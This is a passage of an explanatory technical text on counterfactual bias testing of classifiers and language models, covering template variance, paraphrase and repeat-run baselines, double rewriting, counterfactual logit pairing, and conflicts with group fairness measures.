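| Template | Emily to Lakisha | Greg to Jamal | Anne to Keisha | Average | Average of the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
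| [Name] called the office yesterday. | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.033 |
| We met [name] at the station. | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.037 |
| My neighbour [name] plays the piano. | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.04 | +0.040 |
| Of course it was [name] again. | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.15 | +0.17 | −0.030 |

The substitution effect is +0.02, which suggests that Black names make a text look slightly more toxic. Without the last template, it is −0.03. The true effect depends on how common the last pattern is in the texts the classifier will handle, so neither figure measures it. If the other three patterns are equally common, the average effect is positive only when the last one makes up more than 15% of the texts.

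Leaving out a whole pattern is safer than leaving out a single template. If the test also contained "Of course it was [name] who called", removing either template alone might leave the average positive. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) left out one template at a time in a test with edited photographs, and the direction of the race and gender effects stayed the same in nearly all settings.

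The last step is to split the variance between patterns, names and whatever remains, as in the model for shared templates and names. Suppose every one of S patterns appears with every one of N name pairs. Let $\bar d_{i\cdot}$ be the average for pattern i, $\bar d_{\cdot j}$ the average for name pair j, and $\bar d$ the overall average. Then

$$\hat\sigma_e^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(d_{ij} - \bar d_{i\cdot} - \bar d_{\cdot j} + \bar d)^2}{(S-1)(N-1)}$$

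$$\hat\sigma_s^2 = \text{Var}(\bar d_{i\cdot}) - \frac{\hat\sigma_e^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma_m^2 = \text{Var}(\bar d_{\cdot j}) - \frac{\hat\sigma_e^2}{S}$$

In the example, the variance is about 0.0100 between patterns, about 0.0004 between name pairs and 0.0001 for the remainder. Patterns therefore account for 95% of the variation, names for 4% and the remainder for 1%. The standard error of the average is 0.05 and would still be 0.05 with 1,000 name pairs, so the test gives almost no information about patterns it did not include.

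A mixed-effects model does the same job when some combinations are missing. It must treat names and templates as crossed, meaning each name appears in many templates and each template with many names. Kong's earlier models treated each name pair as if it had its own set of templates, and the corrected intervals were substantially wider. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends reporting the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation so readers can judge how much independent evidence there is.

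Repeating the test with the same prompts can't replace this analysis. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that a prompt's peculiarities are the same in every run. Repeated runs may therefore agree almost perfectly on a result that another prompt would overturn.

### More templates, or no templates

The simplest remedy is to use more sentence patterns and fewer name pairs with each. With the variances from the invented example, 2,400 sentence pairs made from 12 patterns and 200 name pairs would give a standard error of 0.029, while 2,400 made from 240 patterns and ten name pairs would give 0.009.

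Gan and colleagues tested this idea on real answers. They estimated each model's bias score from 200 answers and compared it with the score from the full set of 360 templates. The average error was 10.6 percentage points when all 200 answers came from one template, and 1.9 points when they came from random combinations of template and statement. Not all of the improvement comes from varying the wording, because the templates also differed in the task and the role the model had to play.

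Asking a language model to write more templates may add less variety than it seems to. Shaib and colleagues found that models repeat grammatical patterns more often than human writers do. At least 95% of the film review summaries from one model contained one of that model's common sequences of six part-of-speech tags, regardless of the sampling settings.

Real text is more varied, but using it unedited brings back confounding by topic and tone. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) compared edited and unedited text by measuring how a noun's gender changes BERT's internal representation of it in two collections of Spanish sentences. To edit a sentence, the software changed the noun and every word that has to agree with it, so "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) became "la programadora talentosa". The estimates from edited pairs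 were similar in the two collections, while those from unedited sentences agreed less well.

Amini and colleagues also translated 2,740 template pairs from two English tests of gender bias. These pairs gave a noticeably different estimate from the natural sentences, and the researchers attribute the difference to the templates' narrow range of sentence structures. The translation may also have contributed, because they added "handsome" or "pretty" to the English sentences to get the right gender in Spanish.

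Editing natural sentences often introduces errors. A native speaker judged only 73 of 100 edited sentences correct. Even a grammatical edit can be absurd, as when "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" becomes "The man gave birth to 6 babies". A classifier's output may then reflect the strangeness of the sentence more than the change of gender.

*BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) turns real texts into templates automatically. For gender, the software selects reviews that mention only one person and replaces every name, pronoun and noun that refers to that person with a slot. Filling the slots with "Jake", "he" and "his" or with "Julia", "she" and "her" gives a consistent text. This method produced 3,015 templates from film reviews and 1,769 from tweets, while the Equity Evaluation Corpus has 140 emotional sentence frames for the same purpose.

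Across five models trained on film reviews, BiasFinder found 42,349 pairs in which the predicted sentiment flipped, while the Equity Evaluation Corpus found 22,942. But BiasFinder used 153,866 sentences and the corpus only 8,400, so BiasFinder found about a tenth as many pairs per sentence. With models trained on tweets, BiasFinder found about eight times as many per sentence as the corpus did. Film reviews are long, and a name may matter less in them.

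The fluency of the mined sentences depends on the kind of swap. Two people rated samples from 1 (not fluent) to 3 (fluent). Sentences with names from different countries averaged 3.00, those with a change of gender 2.61, and those with a change of occupation 1.77. The occupation score is below the scale's midpoint of 2, though Asyrofi and colleagues call it passable because it is above 1.5. In one review, an occupation swap changed the "driver of the tour car" to the "secretary of the tour car".

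The filtering also narrows the test, because BiasFinder discards any review in which it detects more than one person. A gender test built this way leaves out comparisons, arguments and most stories. Mined templates also keep the sentence patterns of their source, and those of film reviews may be rare in the comments that a toxicity classifier has to label.

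## Is the effect larger than the response to a harmless edit?

MedQA is a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions, most of them about a patient. Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should not matter and switched every gendered word, for example from "he" to "she". A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. It changed its answer almost as often, on 14.1% of the questions, when the researchers left the gender alone and reworded one sentence. The difference is about seven questions, so the 14.9% figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

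### What a swap changes besides the group

A researcher can change a patient's gender in a text in many ways, such as swapping the pronouns, changing "28F" to "28M", or adding a line that states the gender. A model may respond differently to each of these, in which case "the effect of gender" has no single value. In causal inference, the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect is called treatment variation irrelevance. Each version is also a compound treatment, because the wording changes along with the gender.

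Yang and colleagues list three ways to deal with this. A researcher can define the change so precisely that different versions no longer matter, test many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect over the versions tested. They use a form of the third and test whether the average exceeds the effect of harmless edits. The harmless edit works like a placebo in a drug trial. Patients who get a sugar pill may also improve, so only improvement beyond theirs is evidence that the drug works.

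### A paraphrase of the same size

Paraphrasing more of a text changes more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers to one question when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in 100 patient descriptions, and 14% when they reworded 60%. Comparing a one-word swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless.

To avoid this, they count the tokens each swap changes and ask another model, GPT-5.2, for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens. In one description of a patient with arm pain, the gender swap changed one token out of 58. The matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

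They then measure how far each edit moves the model's output. Besides the flip rate, they use measures based on probabilities. Let P(k) be the model's probability for answer k with the original text, and Q(k) its probability with the edited text. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

It has no upper limit, and exchanging P and Q changes its value. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

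$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 to 1. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the JSD is about 0.02, while the flip rate is unaffected.

Two further measures describe how well the answers before an edit predict the answers after it. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no answers. Mutual information is

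$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ab}\,\log\frac{p_{ab}}{p_{a\cdot}\;p_{\cdot b}}$$

where $p_{ab}$ is the share of texts with answer a before the edit and b after it, and $p_{a\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot b}$ are the overall shares of those answers. For both measures, a lower value means that the edit disrupted more answers.

The test itself is paired. For each text, the researcher subtracts the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the swap:

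$$\Delta_i = \text{JSD}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i^{\text{swap}}) - \text{JSD}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i^{\text{paraphrase}})$$

A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. The flip rate, phi and mutual information each give only one number for a whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues use the bootstrap for them, resampling each text together with both of its edits.

### What the comparison found

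The MedQA result above is for the smaller of two models. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). The JSD was also higher for the swap (p = 0.016). This is weak evidence of a response to gender itself, since neither difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tests on the two models.

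Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. An earlier study had used it to argue that changes of gender and writing style influence language models more than human experts. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The edits swapped the gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases or added colourful language. Comparing each edit with the paraphrase on five measures gave 120 comparisons. Only five were significant after correction, all for colourful language in the smaller model. None of the 60 gender comparisons was significant. With 100 descriptions, though, the tests could easily miss a small effect. The smaller model also answered "yes" to one of the questions 99% of the time, so almost no flips were possible on that question.

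Yang and colleagues next gave the same two Llama models the 70 decision questions in DiscrimEval, a dataset from Tamkin and colleagues. They compared a 60-year-old White man with 14 other profiles that each differed in gender, race or age. In the larger model, changing "White" to "Black" raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of the paraphrase in either model.

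Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, gave a different result. Yang and colleagues used 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. This time they measured direction, with the regression

$$\Delta_i = \beta\,g_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the logit for "professor" with the gender swapped minus the logit for the baseline text, and $g_i$ is +1 if the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 if it does the opposite. The coefficient β is therefore a substitution effect in logits. It was −0.49 for the larger model and −0.52 for the smaller one, with p-values far below 0.001.

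But in the larger model, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more labels than the paraphrase did, and in the smaller one, 0.6 points more. The logits had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so most biographies were far from the threshold and a shift of half a logit rarely changed the label.

### A real effect can be no larger than a paraphrase effect

A classifier's random responses to wording tend to cancel in a signed average, but they add up in an absolute gap, flip rate or Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and can hide a small but consistent effect.

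Suppose a paraphrase changes a classifier's score by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. A name swap changes the score by a random amount from the same distribution, plus 0.02. The table shows the expected result of comparing the two edits on 1,000 sentences, assuming the two random amounts are independent.

| Measure | Name swap | Paraphrase | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
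|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 | 4.5 |
| Absolute gap | 0.0814 | 0.0798 | 0.0016 | 0.6 |

The effect is easy to detect with the signed average but would almost certainly be missed with the absolute gap. A researcher would need about 400 sentences for an 80% chance of detecting it with the signed average, and about 23,000 with the absolute gap.

This matters for the DiscrimEval result because all five measures used there ignore whether a change favours the person. Yang and colleagues say their regression fits less naturally there, since every profile is compared with the same reference person. But they could have subtracted the paraphrase's change in logit from the swap's and run a paired t-test. They don't report the average signed change caused by the paraphrases. If it was close to zero, the shift of +1.00 for Black applicants may be a real directional effect.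 The analysis shows only that the changes from swapping were not clearly larger than those from paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing can also shift a model's outputs in a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues repeated an older study, Q-Pain, in which GPT-2 Large decides whether to treat 50 patients in pain. Five of 28 comparisons between racial and gender groups were significant. However, paraphrasing alone significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 tests, including those corresponding to four of the five significant group comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that the apparent racial bias may largely be sensitivity to wording.

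The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because two effects can both be significant without one explaining the other. The two versions of each patient also came from the same template, while GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrase. If GPT-2 responds to GPT-5.2's style, that would affect the paraphrase comparison but not the comparison between groups.

Yang and colleagues note that even a small rewording of medical text can change the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, so some paraphrases may not be harmless. The swap then needs a larger effect to reach significance, and a result that isn't significant doesn't establish that the swap has no effect. Their probability-based measures also require the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

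A positive control makes a null result easier to interpret. When Yang and colleagues asked "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers, 84 percentage points more than the paraphrase did, so the method can detect at least a very strong effect. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) measured more moderate effects in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They had language models fill in workplace questionnaires as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, then changed one detail of the employee's profile. Changing the role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, education by 0.33 and gender by only 0.06, so the test was sensitive enough to detect changes to details other than gender.

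Even if swapping a name or identity term changes the classifier's output more than a harmless paraphrase does, the classifier may not be responding to the group. It may be responding to the number of tokens in a name, or to how unusual it is to specify "White", which a swap can change but a paraphrase doesn't.

### Running the same text twice

The simplest baseline is to give the model the same text again. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five language models to rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They built 9,346 pairs from hospital records, changing only the patient's gender and first name. Before running the models, they decided to treat a flip rate below 5% as random variation, and all five models exceeded that threshold.

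They also tested a possible remedy for bias, which was to remove the name, age and gender from both texts. Their published example shows that this makes the two texts in a pair identical, so the condition also works as a repeat-run baseline. The ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the man did.

| Model | Flip rate, gender and name swapped | Ratio | Flip rate, identical texts | Ratio |
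|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

Three of the models changed their ratings about as often, or more often, when nothing in the text had changed. Young and Matthews had set the temperature to zero, but this does not make a hosted model's output fully reproducible. A simpler explanation is that most of the original flips had nothing to do with gender, although Young and Matthews say that blinding failed to reduce the flip rate. The comparison is only approximate, because a patient description without an age may be harder to rate consistently.

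DeepSeek's flip rate was almost the same for gender-swapped pairs as for identical texts, but the gender swap had a directional effect. The woman got the less urgent rating in about 8.2% of swapped pairs and the man in 3.8%. With identical texts, the two directions were equally common.

Yang and colleagues compared the repeat-run baseline with the paraphrase baseline on MedPerturb by drawing ten answers to each version of each question. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues note that the two tests use different statistics, which may account for some of the drop from 14 to 2.

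### Swapping names within a group

For a test with names, the closest harmless edit is to swap one name for another from the same group. Young and Matthews did this with names of the same race and gender, such as "Keisha" and "Aaliyah". DeepSeek changed its rating in 9.9% of these pairs, compared with 12.0% when both gender and name changed. The direction of the changes differed much more, with a ratio of 1.02 for same-group names, 1.57 when only the gender words changed, and 2.15 when both gender and name changed. The bias against women therefore can't come from ordinary differences between names.

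Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Same-group names changed 18.5% of its ratings, more than the full swap did. Young and Matthews suggest that the model is more stable when the name matches the stated gender. But they ran the full swap through one hosting service and the same-group names through another. They report running only the altered texts on the second service, so they seem to have compared those ratings with original ratings from the first. If so, differences between the services could have caused many of the flips. This would also explain why three quite different edits (changing only the name, changing only the gender, and removing both) all had flip rates between 18% and 19.2%.

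Another comparison is to swap numerals or invented strings instead of names. Kong did this to follow up the uneven response of words like "who" and "doctor" to a change of name. The test gave no evidence that the imbalance was greater for names, but it can't rule out an effect of identity, because it had only five pairs per condition and the sentences with numerals were worded differently.

### Comparing a group with no group

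*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports that adding demographic information changed 20.3% of answers to medical questions. Six models were given 150 MedQA questions, first as written and then with an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The six openings described men and women as White, Black or Hispanic, which made 5,400 comparisons with the original questions.

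This baseline keeps the medical facts the same, but it doesn't control for the effect of adding an opening. The opening often gave the patient's age as 45, whatever the question said. One edited question began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman", and a model might well change its answer because the text no longer makes sense. The medical models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed without any edit. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues had ten runs of each question and could have used them to measure how often this happens, but they don't report it.

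The 20.3% is uncertain because it doesn't match the paper's rates for the six models, which range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so the overall rate should equal that average.

A fairer test would compare the openings with one another. The openings for a Black man and a White man have the same grammar and mistaken age, so their side effects should be similar. Another option is to add a neutral opening, such as "A 45-year-old patient presents with". Deb Purkayastha and colleagues call their method a stress test and say that it doesn't isolate the effect of race or sex.

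Yang and colleagues tried a fixed irrelevant sentence as a baseline, adding "A family member came with me to the appointment" in MedPerturb. The gender edits still had no significant effect, but hesitant and colourful language now appeared to have strong effects. The language edits changed far more tokens than the added sentence did, so the comparison was uneven.

The choice of baseline also mattered in a second analysis of Q-Pain, which measured the direction of the effect. GPT-2's log-odds of treating a patient were 0.087 lower for Asian men than for White men (p < 0.001) when the baseline was an irrelevant sentence, but only 0.004 lower when it was a paraphrase. The estimate for Black men rose by the same amount, from +0.034 to +0.117. The two supposedly harmless edits must therefore have shifted the model's output by different amounts. When a test compares an edited text about a White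 patient with an unedited text about a patient from another group, any such shift becomes part of the estimated effect of race.

### Rewriting a text twice

Some changes, such as switching from one dialect to another, require rewriting the whole text. Researchers often use a language model for this, and it may also correct typos or make the text more formal. Comparing the classifier's outputs on the original and the rewrite then measures the combined effect of these side effects and the intended change.

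Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose rewriting the text a second time to restore the original attribute. They then compare the two rewrites instead of comparing the first with the original. If the rewriting model corrects typos every time, both texts have correct spelling and the side effect cancels out.

Let Re(x, w) be text x rewritten to have the attribute (w = 1) or not to have it (w = 0), and let f be the score. For a text that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

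$$\delta_i = f\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x_i, 0), 1)\big) - f\big(\text{Re}(x_i, 0)\big)$$

and for a text that starts without it,

$$\delta_i = f\big(\text{Re}(x_i, 1)\big) - f\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x_i, 1), 0)\big)$$

The overall estimate is the average of $\delta_i$ over all the texts.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a reward model, which scores the quality of a chatbot's answers. They chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with "It" again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites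 gives the correct answer of zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Another test used a sentiment classifier and sets of reviews in which the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. Simply comparing long reviews with short ones produced a large false effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted as the link between length and sentiment grew stronger, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed stable.

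Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction, and if their influence on the score adds to that of the attribute without interacting with it. The first assumption would fail if a model wrote more politely whenever it changed a text to be about a minority group, because the estimated effect of the group would then include the effect of the added politeness. The second is doubtful for probabilities near 0 or 1, so logits may be a better choice.

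Rewriting twice also requires an attribute that makes sense for the text. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, "perfectly square" became "frustratingly square". A one-word name swap has no rewriting side effects to remove. Rewriting twice also can't separate the effect of a name from the effects of its spelling, tokens or class associations, because these change whenever the name does.

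## What can a small average effect hide?

Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder before running the classifier makes the substitution effect exactly zero. When Garg and colleagues did this, "Some people are gay" no longer scored higher than "Some people are straight". Both sentences scored 0.61, so a website that deletes comments scoring above 0.5 would have deleted both. A swap test measures only the difference between two texts' scores, so it can't detect when both are too high.

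### Training a classifier to pass the test

The placeholder was one of three training methods in the 2018 experiment. Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labeled toxic or non-toxic. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out 12 others to test whether any improvement extended to new words. Their test comments came from another internet forum, where identity terms are more common. They trained each version of the network ten times, measured the absolute gap only in texts of up to ten tokens, and averaged the results.

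The placeholder method, called blindness, replaces every trained term in a text x with the same placeholder. The classifier f then scores the resulting text, b(x), so the score is f(b(x)). Two texts that differ only in a trained term become identical, so their scores must be equal.

Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments, each with the label of the original. Let J be the ordinary training loss, which is large when a score is far from the label y. Training then minimises

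$$\sum_{x}\Big[J(f(x), y) + \sum_{x'} J(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

where x' runs over the swapped copies of x.

Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the difference between the two texts directly. With g(x) for the logit of text x, training minimises

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \in \Phi(x)}\,|g(x) - g(x')|$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used one randomly chosen swap per comment to save computing time. The table shows the absolute gap after each kind of training.

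| Training | Trained terms, non-toxic comments | Held-out terms, non-toxic comments | Trained terms, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Augmentation did little to reduce the gap, and on non-toxic template sentences it raised the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. Logit pairing with the strongest penalty cut the gap by 99% on trained terms but only 16% on held-out terms. The weakest penalty, a hundredth as strong, did almost as well on held-out terms but left half of the gap on trained terms, so strengthening the penalty helped almost entirely on trained terms.

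The networks' word representations suggest why. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Between pairs of identity terms, it averaged 0.25 after ordinary training and 0.87 after the strongest logit pairing. The network had learned to treat the listed words almost as synonyms, but nothing in that training made it treat an unlisted word the same way. Blindness has this problem too. It gave "Some people are Muslim" a score of 0.61 and "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.16, because "Christian" was a held-out term. The difference, 0.45, is slightly larger than the 0.42 after ordinary training.

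If a developer has trained a classifier on a list of terms, a small gap on that list is weak evidence about any other term. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. All the networks had nearly the same area under the curve (AUC), between 0.962 and 0.964. The AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one.

### A Dutch follow-up

In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) tried augmentation on BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT. They found 2,649 social media posts that mentioned at least one of 85 group terms, such as the Dutch words for "Moroccan" and "woman". They created swapped copies in four ways, two of which involved prompting a language model to rewrite the posts, and retrained the classifier on each set. To test the results, they put the 85 terms into 17 toxic templates, such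 as "destroy [identity term]", and 17 non-toxic ones, such as "hug [identity term]".

Averaged over toxic and non-toxic templates, the gap fell from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16. But it fell only on the non-toxic templates, from 0.36 to 0.011 or less. On the toxic templates, it rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32.

Bauer and colleagues call the increase counterintuitive and suggest that unrealistic swaps may have added noise. For example, one method turned a Dutch idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", into "to make someone white".

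Another possible explanation is that the retrained classifiers became less inclined to call anything offensive. They recognised about 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%, and 81% to 84% of acceptable posts, up from 72%. The gap here depends on predicted labels, so it is small whenever a classifier gives nearly every sentence the same label. A general shift towards "not offensive" would remove most false alarms from the "hug" sentences, so their labels would differ little between terms. It would also bring the "destroy" sentences closer to the threshold, where the choice of term can decide the label.

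The test doesn't show whether the improvement extends to new words, because three of the four methods took their replacements from the same list of terms.

### The cost of ignoring asymmetric pairs

The two texts in an asymmetric pair, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", deserve different labels, so a gap of zero is an error. Garg and colleagues give "black power" and "white power" as another example, where changing one word can turn a harmless comment into a toxic one.

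They expected fewer asymmetric pairs among non-toxic comments. Most swaps of an identity term leave a harmless comment harmless, but if a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, most swaps remove the attack. They therefore tried applying the logit pairing penalty only to non-toxic comments, hoping the network could still distinguish the asymmetric pairs.

This didn't work. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The penalty had again made the identity terms' representations very similar, and the network also used those representations for toxic comments.

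To see how losing these distinctions affected classification, the researchers compared the network with the strongest logit pairing against the ordinary one on toxic comments containing identity terms. The retrained network missed 83 comments that the ordinary one had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these (33%) had an asymmetric counterfactual. The retrained network also caught 20 comments that the ordinary one had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

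Asymmetric pairs therefore explain a substantial part of the loss, but they don't explain 56 of the newly missed comments. The ordinary network may have caught some of these only because the word "gay" raised their scores. It gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98, so almost any comment containing "gay" started near the top of the scale. The retrained network gave that sentence 0.14, so a mildly toxic comment that had crossed the threshold only because of that word would now fall below it.

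### Equal scores for pairs, unequal errors for groups

A classifier affects a website's users through the comments they write. Group fairness measures compare how well the classifier does on the comments that mention each group. One common standard, equality of odds, requires the classifier to have the same true positive rate (the share of toxic comments it catches) and the same false positive rate (the share of non-toxic comments it wrongly flags) for every group.

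An invented example has 200 harmless comments, 100 about gay people and 100 about straight people. Twenty of the comments about gay people contain "sex", mostly in the phrase "same-sex marriage". Twenty of the comments about straight people contain "damn". Classifier A labels a comment toxic if it contains "sex". Classifier B labels a comment toxic if it contains either "damn" or both "gay" and "sex". The table gives the number of false alarms before and after swapping "gay" and "straight".

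| Comments | A, as written | A, after the swap | B, as written | B, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about gay people | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 about straight people | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The swap never changes Classifier A's output, so its substitution effect is zero, but its false positive rate is 20% for comments about gay people and 0% for comments about straight people. Classifier B has a false positive rate of 20% for both groups, but it would label 40 of the 200 comments toxic if they all said "gay" and 20 if they all said "straight", a substitution effect of 10 percentage points.

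The two measures disagree because people write about the groups in different contexts. The error rates for each group reflect those contexts, while the swap test puts each term into contexts where people may rarely use it. If both terms appeared in the same sentences, any difference in those rates would have to come from the terms.

Above all, group measures need a large set of real comments with reliable labels. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released nearly 2 million online comments, 450,000 of them annotated with the identities they mention. One of their measures is the chance that a harmless comment about a group scores lower than a toxic comment from the rest of the data. It needs no threshold, and it falls when a classifier raises the group's scores so much that harmless comments score as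 high as toxic ones.

A group's scores can also have the same average as everyone else's but vary much more. Borkan and colleagues describe an invented case of this that none of their five measures detects.

### Studies that measured both

The methods that reduced the gap in the 2018 experiment had mixed effects on group fairness. After ordinary training, the false positive rates of two identity terms differed by 8.4 percentage points on average, and their true positive rates by 8.2 points. With the strongest logit pairing, the difference in false positive rates fell to 4.1 points, but the difference in true positive rates rose to 11.2, meaning the network's ability to catch toxic comments varied more between terms.

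Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, studied the conflict more closely. In one task, BERT labeled comments about women and men as toxic or non-toxic. The group difference in the table is the true positive rate for comments about women minus the rate for comments about men. The swap effect is the change in the true positive rate when software replaces male gender words in toxic comments with female ones. Both are in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

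| Training | Group difference | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.8 | +2.3 |
| Augmentation | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Oversampling | +2.2 | +5.2 |
| Reweighting | +2.1 | +4.9 |
| Oversampling and augmentation | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | +0.6 | +1.1 |

After ordinary training, BERT caught a smaller share of toxic comments about women than about men, even though switching a toxic comment to female words made BERT more likely to catch it. This can happen if toxic comments about women tend to be harder to recognise for other reasons. Augmentation nearly removed the swap effect but left the group difference almost unchanged. Oversampling repeats training examples from underrepresented groups, and reweighting gives them more influence. Both methods reversed the group difference and doubled the swap effect. Combining either method with augmentation reduced both the group difference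 and the swap effect, although some group differences varied by one or two points between runs.

In the other task, BERT and a similar model predicted people's occupations from biographies in the Bias in Bios collection. Augmentation again reduced the swap effect to almost zero for all 28 occupations without significantly reducing the differences between women and men. For a few occupations, such as pastor, the model favoured one gender by the first measure and the other gender by the second. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) also finds that image classifiers can be counterfactually fair without satisfying group fairness.

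In the Dutch experiment, augmentation improved both kinds of measure overall. The largest difference in error rates between categories of terms, such as religion and nationality, fell from 0.53 to between 0.11 and 0.36. But Bauer and colleagues appear to have calculated this from their templates, where every term occurs in the same sentences. So the result doesn't show that error rates became more equal on real posts, where people discuss different groups in different ways.

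### What a one-word swap leaves unchanged

Much of the difference between groups is in words other than the identity terms. Chen and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier on the same biographies and set its weights for names, pronouns and other explicit gender words to zero. The swap effect was then zero for every occupation, but for most occupations the classifier was still more accurate for one gender than the other. It must have been using other words that are more common in biographies of women or of men.

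Dialect can be one of these other signals, as in Törnberg's tests. Topic is another, as with "same-sex marriage" in the example above.

A text may also refer to a group several times. Changing only the first word of "He and his friends are amazing" gives "She and his friends are amazing", where the pronouns refer to two people instead of one. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) therefore swaps linked words together, so that "She is going to church" could become "He is going to temple". In a toxicity classifier, this raised the flip rate from 4.5% to 6.8% for race and from 2.4% to 5.6% for nationality.

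Lohia presents this as evidence that the new method finds more unfairness. But the method tests all the single swaps as well as the combinations, and it counts a text as flipped if any version gets a different label. Adding versions can therefore raise the flip rate but never lower it, even if the classifier's extra changes are random. Some replacements in the word list, such as "devil" for "god" and "neglect" for "care", could also change the correct label.

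Some texts refer to a group without using any identity term. A comment that attacks women who wear headscarves may not contain "Muslim", so a test that searches for listed terms would skip it. Someone would have to think of adding "headscarf" to the list beforehand, and the word has no obvious counterpart to swap in.

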